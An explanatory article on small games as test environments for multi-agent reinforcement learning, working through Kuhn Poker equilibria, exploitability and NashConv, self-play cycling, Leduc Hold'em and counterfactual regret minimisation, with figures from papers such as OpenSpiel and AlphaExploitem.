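# Hanabi, Kuhn Poker, Leduc Hold'em and Connect Four as test environments for multi-agent learning

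## Why games are used to test agents that learn together

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in one environment. They may be opponents, partners with a shared goal, or something in between. Researchers do much of this work on games, some of them very small. Kuhn Poker and Leduc Hold'em are miniature versions of poker. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player sees every hand except their own. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid to get four in a row.

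When a robot learns its way through a maze with fixed walls, what it learns about a dead end stays true, so its estimates settle down with enough attempts. That stability is lost when a second agent is learning too. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced a widely used software library of games, describes the difficulty in terms of an agent's return, the total reward it collects in a game. The return also depends on what every other player does, so no agent can maximise it in isolation.

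A simple coin game illustrates this. Two players, the matcher and the hider, each put down a coin at the same moment. The hider pays the matcher 2 points if both coins show heads and 1 if both show tails. If the coins differ, the matcher pays the hider 1. Suppose both agents start by always showing heads. The hider loses and learns to show tails. The matcher then loses and learns to show tails too. The hider goes back to heads, and the matcher follows. Each agent learns the right lesson from its own experience at every step, yet the pair can repeat this cycle forever. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, warn that a learning method built for a single agent can fail catastrophically for this reason when it trains against itself.

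Agents that learn as partners face two problems. When a Hanabi team finishes with 17 points, every player receives the same 17, so an agent can't tell from the score which player's hint, perhaps twenty turns earlier, lost the team a card. The number of joint moves also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three agents with six moves each have 216 combinations at every step.

### What a game offers the experimenter

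The first reason to use games is that their rules are exact. Nobody can write down everything that counts as good driving, but a program can work out from the rules of Connect Four who has won. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes games from chess to poker as sophisticated yet well-defined challenges for this reason. Exact rules help only if everyone uses the same ones. Under Hanabi's published rules, a team that makes three wrong plays loses and scores zero. The paper notes that much earlier research instead counted the cards the team had played before it lost. A team that loses after 15 correct plays would score 0 under one rule and 15 under the other, which is enough to reorder a ranking of agents.

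Games are also easy to repeat. An agent can play millions of rounds in simulation, and an experimenter can repeat the whole training from different random starting points to see whether a result was luck. OpenSpiel gives all its games nearly the same programming interface, so a researcher can move a learning algorithm from one game to another with little new code.

In a small game, a computer can also go through every possible course of play and calculate how far an agent falls short of the best possible play. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of game-solving algorithms, and kept the versions from which a perfect opponent could win the least. This search needed an automatic score without noise, which the games provided. The training set had four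 games, including three-player Kuhn Poker and two-player Leduc Hold'em, and the test set had fourteen others.

The same experiment also showed a weakness of small test games, which is that an algorithm can be tuned too closely to them even when its score is exact. When Li and colleagues removed the component of their best evolved algorithm that tracked how volatile its learning was, the error on the training games typically grew about sevenfold. On the fourteen unseen games it grew by about 7 per cent. Most of the component's apparent value therefore came from its fit to the four training games.

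The last advantage of games is that an experimenter can change one rule and leave the rest alone. Ordinary tic-tac-toe is a draw when both sides play well. Phantom tic-tac-toe has the same grid and winning lines, but neither player sees where the other has moved. Rudolph and colleagues calculate that the first player then averages about 0.67 per game under best play on both sides, where a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They also calculate that this average drops to about 0.55 if a player who tries to move onto an occupied square loses the turn instead of picking another square. Experimenters can almost never isolate the effect of a single change like this in real-world tasks, where hidden information, long time spans and unpredictable partners all occur together.

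### Policies, best responses and equilibria

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its move, possibly at random, based on its information state. The information state consists of the agent's own observations and all the moves it has seen. In Kuhn Poker, each player holds one card from a jack, a queen and a king. A player who holds the queen and faces a bet is in one information state, but the opponent may hold either the jack or the king. The policy must give the same instruction in both cases, such as "call one time in three". Lanctot and colleagues define a game of perfect information as one in which every information state contains a single possible history of play. Connect Four is such a game because both players see every move.

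When cards are hidden, the best play in one situation can depend on how the opponent would play in others. In Kuhn Poker, whether a player with the queen should call a bet depends on how often the opponent bets with the jack compared with the king. The opponent holds only one of those cards in any given deal, so the right reply depends partly on what the opponent would have done with the other card. Bard and colleagues say that hidden information entangles an agent's behaviour across many states. An agent therefore cannot perfect its play one situation at a time.

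In a zero-sum game, such as the coin game or either poker game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, such as Hanabi, all players receive the same score. Lanctot and colleagues call these identical-interest games. Many games fall between the two extremes, and their players' interests partly overlap.

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also includes past versions of the agent, which give the learner more varied opponents. Self-play removes the need to find a good opponent, and the opponent improves as the agent does. It does not guarantee that the agent will do well against anyone else.

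A best response is the policy that scores highest against a fixed policy. If the hider always shows heads, the matcher's best response is to always play heads, which earns 2 points a round. If the hider tosses a fair coin, heads is still the best response because it earns an average of 0.5 points a round, while tails averages 0.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own. In the coin game, both players reach it by showing heads with probability 2/5. Against this matcher, the hider loses 0.2 points on average whichever side it shows. Showing heads loses 2 points two times in five and wins 1 point three times in five, while showing tails loses 1 point three times in five and wins 1 point two times in five. The hider therefore can't gain by changing its policy, and the same calculation shows that the matcher can't either. The game value is the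 average result for the first player of a zero-sum game when both play an equilibrium. If the matcher counts as first player, the value here is 0.2, so the matcher has the advantage.

Exploitability measures how far a policy is from this ideal. It is the amount a best-responding opponent wins on average against the policy when the two alternate roles. The policy has to cover both seats, so write π₁ for its play as first player and π₂ for its play as second, b₁ for the best response to π₂, b₂ for the best response to π₁, and u₁ and u₂ for the average winnings of the two seats. In a zero-sum game:

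exploitability(π) = ½ × [ u₁(b₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, b₂) ]

Exploitability is half the sum of what a best responder wins in each role. If an agent tosses a fair coin in both roles, a best responder wins 0.5 a round as matcher and breaks even as hider by showing tails, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25. Against the equilibrium policy, a best responder wins 0.2 as matcher and loses 0.2 as hider, so the exploitability is zero. Alternating the roles cancels the matcher's built-in advantage, which would otherwise look like skill.

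Lanctot and colleagues also define NashConv, which adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response but, unlike exploitability, does not divide the sum by the number of players. The fair-coin agent's NashConv is 0.5, twice its exploitability. Published results for Leduc use both measures, and the OpenSpiel paper plots some learning curves for the game in exploitability and others in NashConv. A reader who mistakes one measure for the other can think an algorithm is twice as good or twice as bad as it is.

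Rudolph and colleagues give two reasons to care about exploitability. An agent with zero exploitability cannot lose on average to anyone, provided it plays each role half the time, and in complex games, agents with low but nonzero exploitability also tend to beat opponents reliably in practice. But low exploitability does not mean an agent wins as much as it could from weak opponents. The equilibrium matcher earns 0.2 a round from a hider who always shows heads, while the best response to that hider earns ten times as much. An agent tuned to exploit weak opponents can therefore score more against them than an equilibrium player does and still be easy to beat.

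Direct matches between agents cannot replace the measure, because results may be intransitive, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. An agent that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors form such a cycle, so the winner depends on which agents enter.

### Why equilibria combine in poker and clash in Hanabi

A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, and Kuhn Poker has a whole family of them. With two players this does no harm, because the equilibria are interchangeable. If the game is worth *v* to the first player, then the first player's strategy in any equilibrium guarantees at least *v* against every opponent, because otherwise the opponent could gain by changing strategy. Likewise, the second player's strategy in any equilibrium limits the first player to at most *v*. When the two strategies come from different equilibria, both guarantees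 still hold, so the first player receives exactly *v*. Two laboratories can therefore compute equilibria independently, and their agents will have the same protection against every opponent.

The argument applies only to two-player games with opposed payoffs. In a simple common-payoff game, one partner sees a card that is red or blue, with equal chances, and raises the left or right hand. The other partner sees only the hand and must name the colour. Both score 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The partners can score 1 every time by following a convention, which is an agreement on what a move signals. "Left means red" and "left means blue" work equally well. But if a signaller trained on one convention meets a guesser trained on the other, the guesser always names the wrong colour and they score 0, which is worse than guessing blindly.

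This game has a third, bad kind of equilibrium, in which the signaller raises a hand at random and the guesser ignores it, so they score 1/2 on average. Neither can improve alone, because the guesser would ignore a meaningful signal and would learn nothing by attending to a random one. Bard and colleagues note that Hanabi also has equilibria in which nobody communicates and nobody has a reason to start, and that agents that learn separately can find these hard to leave. So although a NashConv of zero means best play in two-player poker, in a cooperative game it may mean only that the team is stuck. Researchers therefore score Hanabi agents by points.

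The guarantee also fails with more than two players, even when the game is zero-sum. Li and colleagues report exploitability for three- and four-player Kuhn Poker, where zero exploitability means that no single player can gain by changing its policy. It doesn't ensure a safe result for any player whose opponents play other policies.

### The four games compared

OpenSpiel includes all four games. Its *Available games* classifies the three card games as games of chance with imperfect information, and Connect Four as deterministic with perfect information. The horizon in the table is the number of decisions from the start to the end of a game. A relabelling symmetry is a way of renaming parts of a game that leaves the game unchanged.

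| | Kuhn Poker | Leduc Hold'em | Hanabi | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 2 | 2 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Payoff | Zero-sum | Zero-sum | Common, 0 to 25 points | Zero-sum |
| Hidden | Opponent's card | Opponent's card | One's own hand | Nothing |
| Chance | The deal | The deal and one shared card | The order of the deck | None |
| Horizon | 2 or 3 | 2 to 8 | Up to 71 in a perfect two-player game | 7 to 42 |
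| Size | 12 information states | 936 information states | About 10⁵⁶ deck orders | About 4.5 trillion positions |
| Role symmetry | No | No | Nearly: turn order differs, the score is shared | No |
| Relabelling symmetry | None | The two cards of each rank | 120 renamings of the colours | Left–right mirror image |
| Best play known? | Yes, by hand | Yes, by computer | No | Yes, a first-player win |

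Kuhn Poker and Leduc Hold'em also have versions for more players, but the figures are for the standard two-player games. Kuhn's 12 information states are the three possible cards times the four points at which a player must decide. The Leduc figure comes from Rudolph and colleagues, who also count 9,457 states in that game, including finished ones. Hanabi's horizon of 71 turns follows from the figures Bard and colleagues give for a team that completes all five colours: 25 cards played, at most 17 discarded and at most 29 hints. A team that gives up on a perfect score can discard more and play longer. The 120 renamings are the 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 ways of permuting five colours. Each renaming turns a working set of signals into another that works equally well among players who share it, which is largely why Hanabi is difficult to play with unfamiliar partners.

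The sizes are in different units, and a bigger number doesn't necessarily mean a harder game. Connect Four has billions of times more positions than Leduc Hold'em has information states, but it is the only one of the four games with no hidden information, so players have no cards to bluff about and no need to signal to a partner. A program can solve any Connect Four position by looking ahead, without considering what the players would have done elsewhere in the game. A position is won if some move leads to one that is lost for the opponent, and this reasoning can be applied backward from finished games to the empty board. An agent that plays badly has misjudged a position it could see in full. Perfect play doesn't show how the agent would handle hidden information, such as when it holds a queen in poker and the opponent bets.

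## Kuhn Poker, a bluffing game that can be solved by hand

With 2,598,960 possible five-card hands alone, real poker was too large to analyze fully in 1950. Harold Kuhn considered this a purely computational obstacle, and in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) he shrank the game until he could write down every optimal policy for both players. The smaller game still includes bluffing, which means betting with a weak card in the hope that an opponent with a stronger card will fold.

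The deck has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts a one-chip ante into the pot and receives one card, while the third stays face down. Player one either checks, adding no chips, or bets one chip. After a bet, player two can fold and lose the ante, or call by adding a chip. After a check, player two can check or bet one chip, and if player two bets, player one must fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains 2 chips after a call and 1 chip otherwise. There are six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, so the game can play out in 30 ways.

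The game has 12 information states, three at each of four decision points. Player one decides at the opening, and again after checking if player two bets. Player two decides after a check or after a bet.

### Solving the game by indifference

Some decisions need no calculation. Nobody should fold a king or call with a jack. Nobody gains by betting the queen either, because a jack folds to the bet and a king calls it. That leaves five probabilities to find:

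- α, how often player one bets the jack, and *k*, how often player one bets the king
- *q*, how often player one calls with the queen after checking
- *b*, how often player two bets the jack after a check, and *c*, how often player two calls a bet with the queen

A player that mixes two actions in equilibrium must get the same expected payoff from both, or it would do better to drop the worse one. So each player's frequencies must make the opponent indifferent between the actions the opponent mixes.

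Take player one with the jack. Checking always loses 1 chip, at the showdown or by folding. Betting loses 2 against a king. Against a queen it wins 1 if player two folds and loses 2 if player two calls. The two options are equal when

½ × (−2) + ½ × [(1 − *c*) − 2*c*] = −1, which gives *c* = 1/3.

Now give player one the queen, and let player two bet after a check. The bet comes from a king every time player two has one, and from a jack with probability *b*. Folding loses 1, so calling must lose 1 on average too:

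2 × (*b* − 1) / (*b* + 1) = −1, which gives *b* = 1/3.

Player two's policy is therefore unique. It bluffs with the jack one time in three and calls with the queen one time in three.

Player one's frequencies come from the same two kinds of decision with the seats exchanged. When player two holds the queen and faces a bet, calling and folding are equal if 2 × (α − *k*) / (α + *k*) = −1, so *k* = 3α. Player one must bet the king three times as often as the jack. When player two holds the jack after a check, player one has either a queen, which always checks, or a king, which checks with probability 1 − 3α. Bluffing and checking are equal if

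[(1 − 3*q*) − 2 × (1 − 3α)] / (2 − 3α) = −1, which gives *q* = α + 1/3.

Nothing determines α itself, except that 3α is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Any value from 0 to 1/3 gives an equilibrium.

| Probability of betting or calling | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player one, opening | α | 0 | 3α |
| Player one, facing a bet after checking | 0 | α + 1/3 | 1 |
| Player two, after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
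| Player two, facing a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Against player two's equilibrium policy, player one earns an average of −1 with the jack, −1/3 with the queen and 7/6 with the king, whichever α player one has chosen. The game value is the average of these three, −1/18, so player one loses about 0.056 chips a hand under perfect play. Kuhn attributed this loss to having to take the initiative.

Kuhn also solved the game for other bet sizes. If the bet is smaller than the ante, player one has one optimal policy, which bets every king and bluffs with some jacks (α = 1/3 in the table). If the bet is larger than the ante but less than twice as large, the one optimal policy never opens with a bet (α = 0). When the bet equals the ante, and only then, every policy between these two is also optimal. Once the bet reaches twice the ante, neither player needs to bluff and the game is worth exactly 0.

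### Why self-play goes round in circles

An agent that kept switching to a best response against its latest opponent would cycle, as the coin-game players did, and never find these frequencies. The cycle can be seen when most of both policies are fixed, with player one betting every king, and the agents adjust only whether player one bluffs with the jack and whether player two calls with the queen.

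1. Player one always bluffs. A bet now comes from a jack as often as from a king, so calling with the queen averages 0 and folding loses 1. Player two learns always to call.
2. Player two always calls. A bluff with the jack now loses 2 every time and a check loses 1, so player one learns never to bluff.
3. Player one never bluffs. Every bet comes from a king, so calling with the queen loses 2 and folding loses 1. Player two learns always to fold.
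4. Player two always folds the queen. A bluff wins 1 against the queen and loses 2 against the king, an average of −1/2, which beats the −1 from checking. Player one learns always to bluff, and the cycle starts again.

The equilibrium of this reduced game, where both probabilities are one third, is in the middle of the cycle, and the agents never settle there.

Smaller learning steps do not solve the problem. Follow-the-regularised-leader rules move probability gradually towards the actions with the best record so far, with an added term that stops the policy from jumping to a single action. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that these rules keep bringing the players back arbitrarily close to where they started in two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, which gives every action some probability. Perolat,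 Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, extended the result to games with several moves and hidden information. The theorem does not cover complete Kuhn Poker, because no equilibrium ever folds a king, but it does cover the two-decision version above.

One remedy is to use the average of all the policies played so far instead of the latest one. In fictitious play, an old method of this kind, each player responds to the opponent's average play so far. Player two calls with the queen when player one's average bluffing rate exceeds one third and folds when it is lower. Player one bluffs when player two has called with the queen less than a third of the time. The latest actions still swing between extremes, but the averages approach the equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard algorithm for solving poker games,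 also returns an average policy.

When a neural network holds the policy, averaging the behaviour of thousands of past networks is difficult, so Perolat and colleagues changed the reward. They penalized each player for moving away from a reference policy and added the penalty to the opponent's reward, which keeps the game zero-sum. With this change, the current policy itself converges exponentially fast, but to the equilibrium of a slightly different game. They then made that equilibrium the new reference and repeated the process. They proved that the sequence reaches the original equilibrium if all the game's equilibria are fully mixed, and they conjecture that the same holds for other games. Only the conjecture covers their Kuhn Poker example, which uses a new reference every 40,000 steps.

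### What a match against an equilibrium player hides

Playing a new agent against Kuhn Poker's known solution is a much weaker test than it looks, though it is the obvious one to use.

Suppose player one bets every jack and king, checks every queen, and folds the queen if player two then bets. Relative to how often it bets kings, this player bluffs three times as often as any equilibrium allows. Every equilibrium strategy for player one also calls with the queen at least a third of the time. Here is this player's average result in chips for each deal, first against player two's equilibrium policy and then against a best responder.

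| Player one's card | Player two's card | Against equilibrium | Against a best responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | 0 | −2 |
| Jack | King | −2 | −2 |
| Queen | Jack | +1/3 | −1 |
| Queen | King | −1 | −1 |
| King | Jack | +1 | +1 |
| King | Queen | +4/3 | +2 |
| **Average** | | **−1/18** | **−1/2** |

The best responder changes the equilibrium policy in two ways. It calls every bet with the queen, because player one bets jacks and kings equally often. It also bets the jack after every check, because player one checks only the queen and will fold it. Player one then loses half a chip a hand, nine times as much as under perfect play. Against the equilibrium policy, player one loses only 1/18 of a chip a hand, the same as a perfect first player would.

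The tie arises because player two's equilibrium frequencies make player one indifferent between betting and checking the jack, between calling and folding the queen, and between betting and checking the king. All eight combinations of these choices therefore earn player one −1/18 of a chip per hand on average. Kuhn's payoff table lists the eight combinations against the four policies that remain sensible for player two. The worst average loss ranges from 1/6 of a chip for the most careful combination to 1/2 for three others, including the one in the table above.

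If the same agent plays the equilibrium policy when it sits second, its exploitability is ½ × (−1/18 + 1/2) = 2/9 of a chip. Its expected winnings would still be exactly 0 in a match with alternating seats against an equilibrium player, so playing more hands would not show a difference between the two.

An equilibrium opponent does expose outright mistakes. A first player who opens by betting the queen earns −1/2 with that card instead of −1/3, and so loses an extra 1/18 of a chip per hand averaged over all deals. But an equilibrium opponent does not expose a player who chooses between two reasonable actions with the wrong frequency, and those decisions matter most in poker.

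### AlphaExploitem and the money equilibrium play leaves behind

The same indifference hurts the equilibrium player against a weak opponent. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, wrote a set of deliberately flawed Kuhn players, two of which make opposite errors. The Maniac bets every jack and calls every bet with the queen. The Nit never bets a jack and folds every queen to a bet. When the seats alternate, equilibrium play earns exactly 0 a hand against either of them, while a best responder earns 0.25.

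No single calling frequency for player two's queen is best against both the Maniac and the Nit. When the Maniac opens with a bet, folding the queen loses one chip more on average than calling, yet the equilibrium player folds two times in three. The Nit opens only with kings, so calling always loses an extra chip, and the equilibrium player still calls one time in three.

AlphaExploitem is an agent that tries to infer how its opponent plays from earlier hands. It extends AlphaHoldem, a 2022 poker agent that learned by self-play. AlphaExploitem's network receives the agent's cards, the betting in the current hand, and a record of every completed hand against the same opponent. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, condenses each past hand into a list of numbers and then compares the condensed hands with one another. The transformer processes only completed hands, so the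 researchers can hide the history and measure how much of the winnings depends on it.

The agent trained against three groups of opponents. The first was a league of its strongest past versions, in which a new version replaced the weakest member if it had a higher rating. The second held frozen earlier versions of the agent, whose varied flaws were meant to prepare it for opponents nobody had designed. The third consisted of seven fixed weak policies, including the Maniac, the Nit and the Folder, which never bets and always folds, even with a king. Murgoci and colleagues then tested the agent on these seven policies and seven it had never met, and repeated the training eight times from different random starting points. The last row of the table averages the best-response winnings that the paper lists for each opponent.

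| Chips per hand at Kuhn Poker | Seven training opponents | Seven unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| The same agent with its history hidden | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Equilibrium policy | 0.079 | 0.038 |
| Best response to each opponent | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The agent collects more than nine tenths of the available winnings against the training opponents, but most of the gain disappears when it cannot see earlier hands. Against unseen opponents it collects about half, which is still well over twice what the equilibrium policy wins. One of the unseen opponents plays so close to equilibrium that nobody could win more than 0.001 a hand from it.

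Murgoci and colleagues compare the agent mainly with a version of AlphaHoldem trained only in the league. That baseline won about 0.03 from the training opponents, less than half of what the equilibrium policy wins, so it played this game poorly. The agent's gain is twelvefold over the baseline but nearly fivefold over the equilibrium policy, which is the fairer comparison.

Equally safe policies can earn quite different amounts from the same weak player, so even this yardstick depends on which equilibrium one picks. Against the Folder, a first player using the equilibrium with bluffing rate α earns 2α/3 a hand, which is 0 at α = 0 and 2/9 at α = 1/3. The paper gives α as 1/3, but its reported result of 0.0667 for this match corresponds to α = 1/10, and its other first-seat results fit that value too. With α = 1/3, the equilibrium policy's average against the training opponents rises from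 0.079 to about 0.095, and the comparison still holds.

The paper also claims that learning to exploit did not weaken the agent against good players. Its evidence is a set of matches against an equilibrium policy, but the jack-and-king bettor would lose nothing extra in such a match in Kuhn Poker. An opponent can also trap an agent that adapts by playing badly on purpose for a while and then punishing the adjustment. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) includes roughly this type of opponent in its Kuhn experiments, one that plays at random for 100 hands and a full best response for the next 900. The only opponent in AlphaExploitem's Kuhn test set that changes strategy switches between Maniac and Folder every 50 hands whatever the agent does, so it never sets this trap.

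### A correctness test, and little more

The game's main use today is to check that an algorithm works. An implementation that should find an equilibrium must return a value of −1/18, and player two's bluffing and calling rates must both approach 1/3. If they don't, the code has an error or has not run long enough. Player one's rates can vary, so two correct programs may return α = 0.05 and α = 0.25. In both, the king's betting rate should be three times the jack's, and the queen's calling rate should exceed the jack's betting rate by 1/3. Computing exploitability avoids the need to compare rates, and with 30 possible plays it takes a computer no noticeable time.

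Passing this test is weak evidence that an algorithm will work in larger games. A complete policy for Kuhn Poker consists of 12 probabilities, so a program can store each one separately and visit every information state thousands of times. It never has to choose an action in a situation it hasn't met, which is the main use of a neural network in a large game. Players receive no new cards between bets, so a player's hand never gets stronger or weaker. Each round has at most three decisions, so an agent also has little trouble working out which one lost the money.

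Kuhn Poker also offers little material for studying opponents. Murgoci and colleagues point out that one hand reveals only a card and a short betting sequence, which they say is why their agent had almost no information to use once they hid the earlier hands.

*Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) gives an exact equilibrium for Kuhn Poker with a deck of any size from three cards up and the other rules unchanged. Researchers can therefore measure how an algorithm's error grows with the size of the deck.

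### Three and four players

Adding a third player changes the problem more than adding cards does. The three-player game has 48 information states and uses four cards, jack to ace. It still allows only one bet, which each of the other players may call or fold in turn. Two-player poker has a single game value, and any equilibrium policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) showed in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* that neither property holds in the three-player game.

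They found a family of equilibria in which player one always opens with a check and player two sometimes bluffs with one of the two lowest cards. Let β be the bluffing rate that matters, between 0 and 1/4. The average winnings in chips are then:

- player one: −(1/2 + β) / 24
- player two: −(1/2) / 24
- player three: (1 + β) / 24

Player two loses 1/48 of a chip per hand at every value of β from 0 to 1/4, so it has no reason of its own to prefer one value to another. But raising β from 0 to 1/4 increases player one's loss by half, from 1/48 to 1/32 of a chip per hand, and player three gains the difference. All three players remain in equilibrium throughout. In a competition, player two's choice of β would amount to deciding which rival wins.

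Policies from different equilibria also may not form an equilibrium when combined. Szafron and colleagues give an example in which the players follow policies from different equilibria in the family. Player two's loss grows from 1/48 to 1/32, and it could recover the difference by changing policy. They advise choosing the member of the family with the best worst case, assuming the others also play within the family. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) builds an agent on such a choice but acknowledges that an agent that models its opponents might do better. That uncertainty is part of the game's appeal as a test, and the Annual Computer Poker Competition used the game for several years.

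The three-player game is also harder to solve. With two players, finding an equilibrium is a linear program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. With three, the equations multiply the players' probabilities together, and neither fictitious play nor counterfactual regret minimisation is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In practice regret minimisation has often come close, and Szafron and colleagues discovered their family of equilibria by studying its output. An exact general solver came later. Ganzfried (2026), in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, reports that an earlier version of his method failed to solve the full three-player game within 24 hours. After he derived limits on how large some of the unknowns could be, all eight variants he tried found an equilibrium in under 17 seconds, while the same solver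 without the limits found none in the 300 seconds he allowed.

The four-player version has a fifth card and 160 information states. Li and colleagues tuned their algorithms partly on the three-player game and reserved the four-player game for testing, so comparing the two shows whether an improvement still holds with one more player. Even the four-player version has far fewer information states than two-player Leduc Hold'em.

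## Leduc Hold'em and the measurement of exploitability

In Kuhn Poker, a hand's strength is fixed at the deal. Leduc Hold'em adds a public card that can change it and a second round of betting, but the game is still small enough for a computer to search completely. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2005) created it in *Bayes' Bluff* to test poker programs that learn an opponent's habits. They also worked on Texas Hold'em, but that game has about 10¹⁸ states, so even the best response to a known opponent is hard to compute.

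The six-card Leduc deck has a jack, a queen and a king in each of two suits. Each player antes 1 chip, receives one private card and bets. The dealer then turns one of the remaining four cards face up, and the players bet again. Every bet or raise is 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, and each round allows one bet and one raise. A player whose card matches the public card has a pair and wins. If nobody has a pair, the higher card wins, and equal cards split the pot. A player can lose at most 1 + 2 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 13 chips.

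Leduc Hold'em has 936 information states. A player may have to decide at six points in a betting round: at the opening, after a check, after a bet, after a check and a bet, after a bet and a raise, and after a check, a bet and a raise. With six possible private cards, this gives 6 × 6 = 36 states in the first round. Five betting sequences lead to the second round, where a player can see 30 combinations of private and public card, which adds 5 × 6 × 30 = 900 states. Suits never decide who wins, so a program that ignores them needs only 288 states.

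### What the second round adds

A jack is the worst card at the deal, but one time in five the public card is the other jack, which makes the hand unbeatable, even by a king. A first-round call therefore partly pays for the chance to improve, and an agent can't judge the call without estimating how the second round will go.

Betting in the first round also gives away information that matters in the second, when bets double to 4 chips. Suppose player two holds a queen, and player one opens by betting every king and one jack in four. Player one was equally likely to hold a king or a jack before the bet, but the odds of a king over a jack are four to one after it. If player two calls and the public card is a king, the odds fall to two to one because only one other king remains. If the public card is a jack, they rise to eight to one. If player one bet only kings, player two would know the hand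 before the second round began.

When a player folds, the hand ends without either player showing their private card. Southey and colleagues saw that this missing information can mislead a program that learns from observed frequencies. After losing a few showdowns, the program could estimate that its opponent always had the winning hand. It then folded so often that it never saw the cards that would have corrected this estimate.

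Their own learners started from a broad range of possible opponents and narrowed it hand by hand. In matches of 200 hands, repeated 1,000 times, two of the three versions reached a steady winning rate within about ten hands. The researchers drew the opponents from the same range the learners assumed, which is the easiest case for this method. Because Leduc is small, they could compute the best response to each opponent and an exact equilibrium, so they knew how much a perfect exploiter and a perfectly cautious player would have won.

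### How counterfactual regret minimisation works

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) computes an equilibrium by making repeated passes through the game tree, the diagram of every possible course of play. The program controls both players, who usually start by choosing at random. On each pass it does the following at every information state:

1. It works out what each action would earn on average under the two current policies. It weights each possible hidden card by the probability that the deal and the opponent's moves lead there, as if the player had deliberately steered towards this state. This is the "counterfactual" part.
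2. It subtracts what the player's current policy earns there. The difference is the action's regret, which is positive if the player should have chosen the action more often.
3. It adds the regret to a running total for that action.
4. It sets the next policy in proportion to the positive totals, a rule called regret matching.

Kuhn Poker gives a small example of the first two steps. Player two holds the queen and faces a bet from player one, who bets every king and half the jacks. Each of the two possible deals has probability 1/6. Calling is worth 1/6 × 1/2 × 2 − 1/6 × 2 = −1/6, and folding is worth −(1/12 + 1/6) = −1/4. If player two currently calls one time in three, the policy is worth −2/9. The regret is +1/18 for calling and −1/36 for folding, so player two will call more often, which is right against someone who bluffs too much.

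Write *r*ᵗ(*I*, *a*) for the regret of action *a* at information state *I* on pass *t*, and *R*ᵀ(*I*, *a*) for its total after *T* passes. The next policy is

σᵀ⁺¹(*I*, *a*) = max(*R*ᵀ(*I*, *a*), 0) / Σ_b max(*R*ᵀ(*I*, *b*), 0)

where the sum runs over all the actions *b* available at that state. If no total is positive, the program gives every action the same probability.

Suppose the regret totals are −1 for folding, 2 for calling and 1 for raising. The positive totals add up to 3, so the next policy folds with probability 0, calls with probability 2/3 and raises with probability 1/3. Suppose that on the next pass folding is worth −1, calling 0.5 and raising −1. The policy's expected value is 2/3 × 0.5 − 1/3 × 1 = 0, so the new regrets are −1, 0.5 and −1. The totals become −2, 2.5 and 0, so the next policy always calls.

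Zinkevich and colleagues, who introduced CFR in 2007, proved that a player's regret over the whole game cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets at the individual information states. The program can therefore handle each state separately, even though hidden cards link the states.

### Why the average policy converges

In the example, the probability of raising fell from one third to zero in a single pass. Such swings can continue for as long as the program runs, as in the Kuhn Poker cycle, but the regret per pass still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*T*.

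If both players have small regret, their average policies are hard to exploit. Let *ū* be player one's average winnings over all the passes, and suppose each player's regret per pass is at most ε. Then no fixed policy could have earned player one more than *ū* + ε on average against the sequence of policies that player two used. A fixed policy earns the same on average against that sequence as it does against player two's average policy, so a best response to player two's average policy wins at most *ū* + ε. By the same reasoning, a best response to player one's average policy wins at most −*ū* + ε. Exploitability is half the sum of these two best-response winnings, so it is at most ε. The argument does not bound the exploitability of the final policies. It also requires a two-player zero-sum game, because otherwise *ū* does not cancel.

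When CFR computes this average, it weights each pass by the probability that the player's own moves lead to the state in question. If a player raised in the first round on only one pass in ten, its strategy for the states after that raise was not used on the other nine, so those nine do not count toward the average for those states.

The variant CFR+ resets any negative total to zero and gives later passes more weight in the average. In the example, folding would have a total of 0 instead of −2, so it would return to the policy after one pass in which it did well.

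### Computing exploitability exactly

Exploitability depends on the best response to a policy. Finding that response is easier than solving the game because, once one player's policy is fixed, that player's moves can be treated as chance events, like the deal. Southey and colleagues describe a best-response calculation that starts at the ends of the game tree and works back.

- At each possible end of the hand, multiply the responder's winnings by the probability that the deal and the fixed policy lead there.
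- Where the dealer or the fixed player acts, add up the values of the branches.
- Where the responder acts, add up each action's value over all the cards the opponent might hold, and only then keep the best action.

The value at the root of the tree is a best responder's average winnings in that seat. The program repeats the walk for the other seat and averages the two values.

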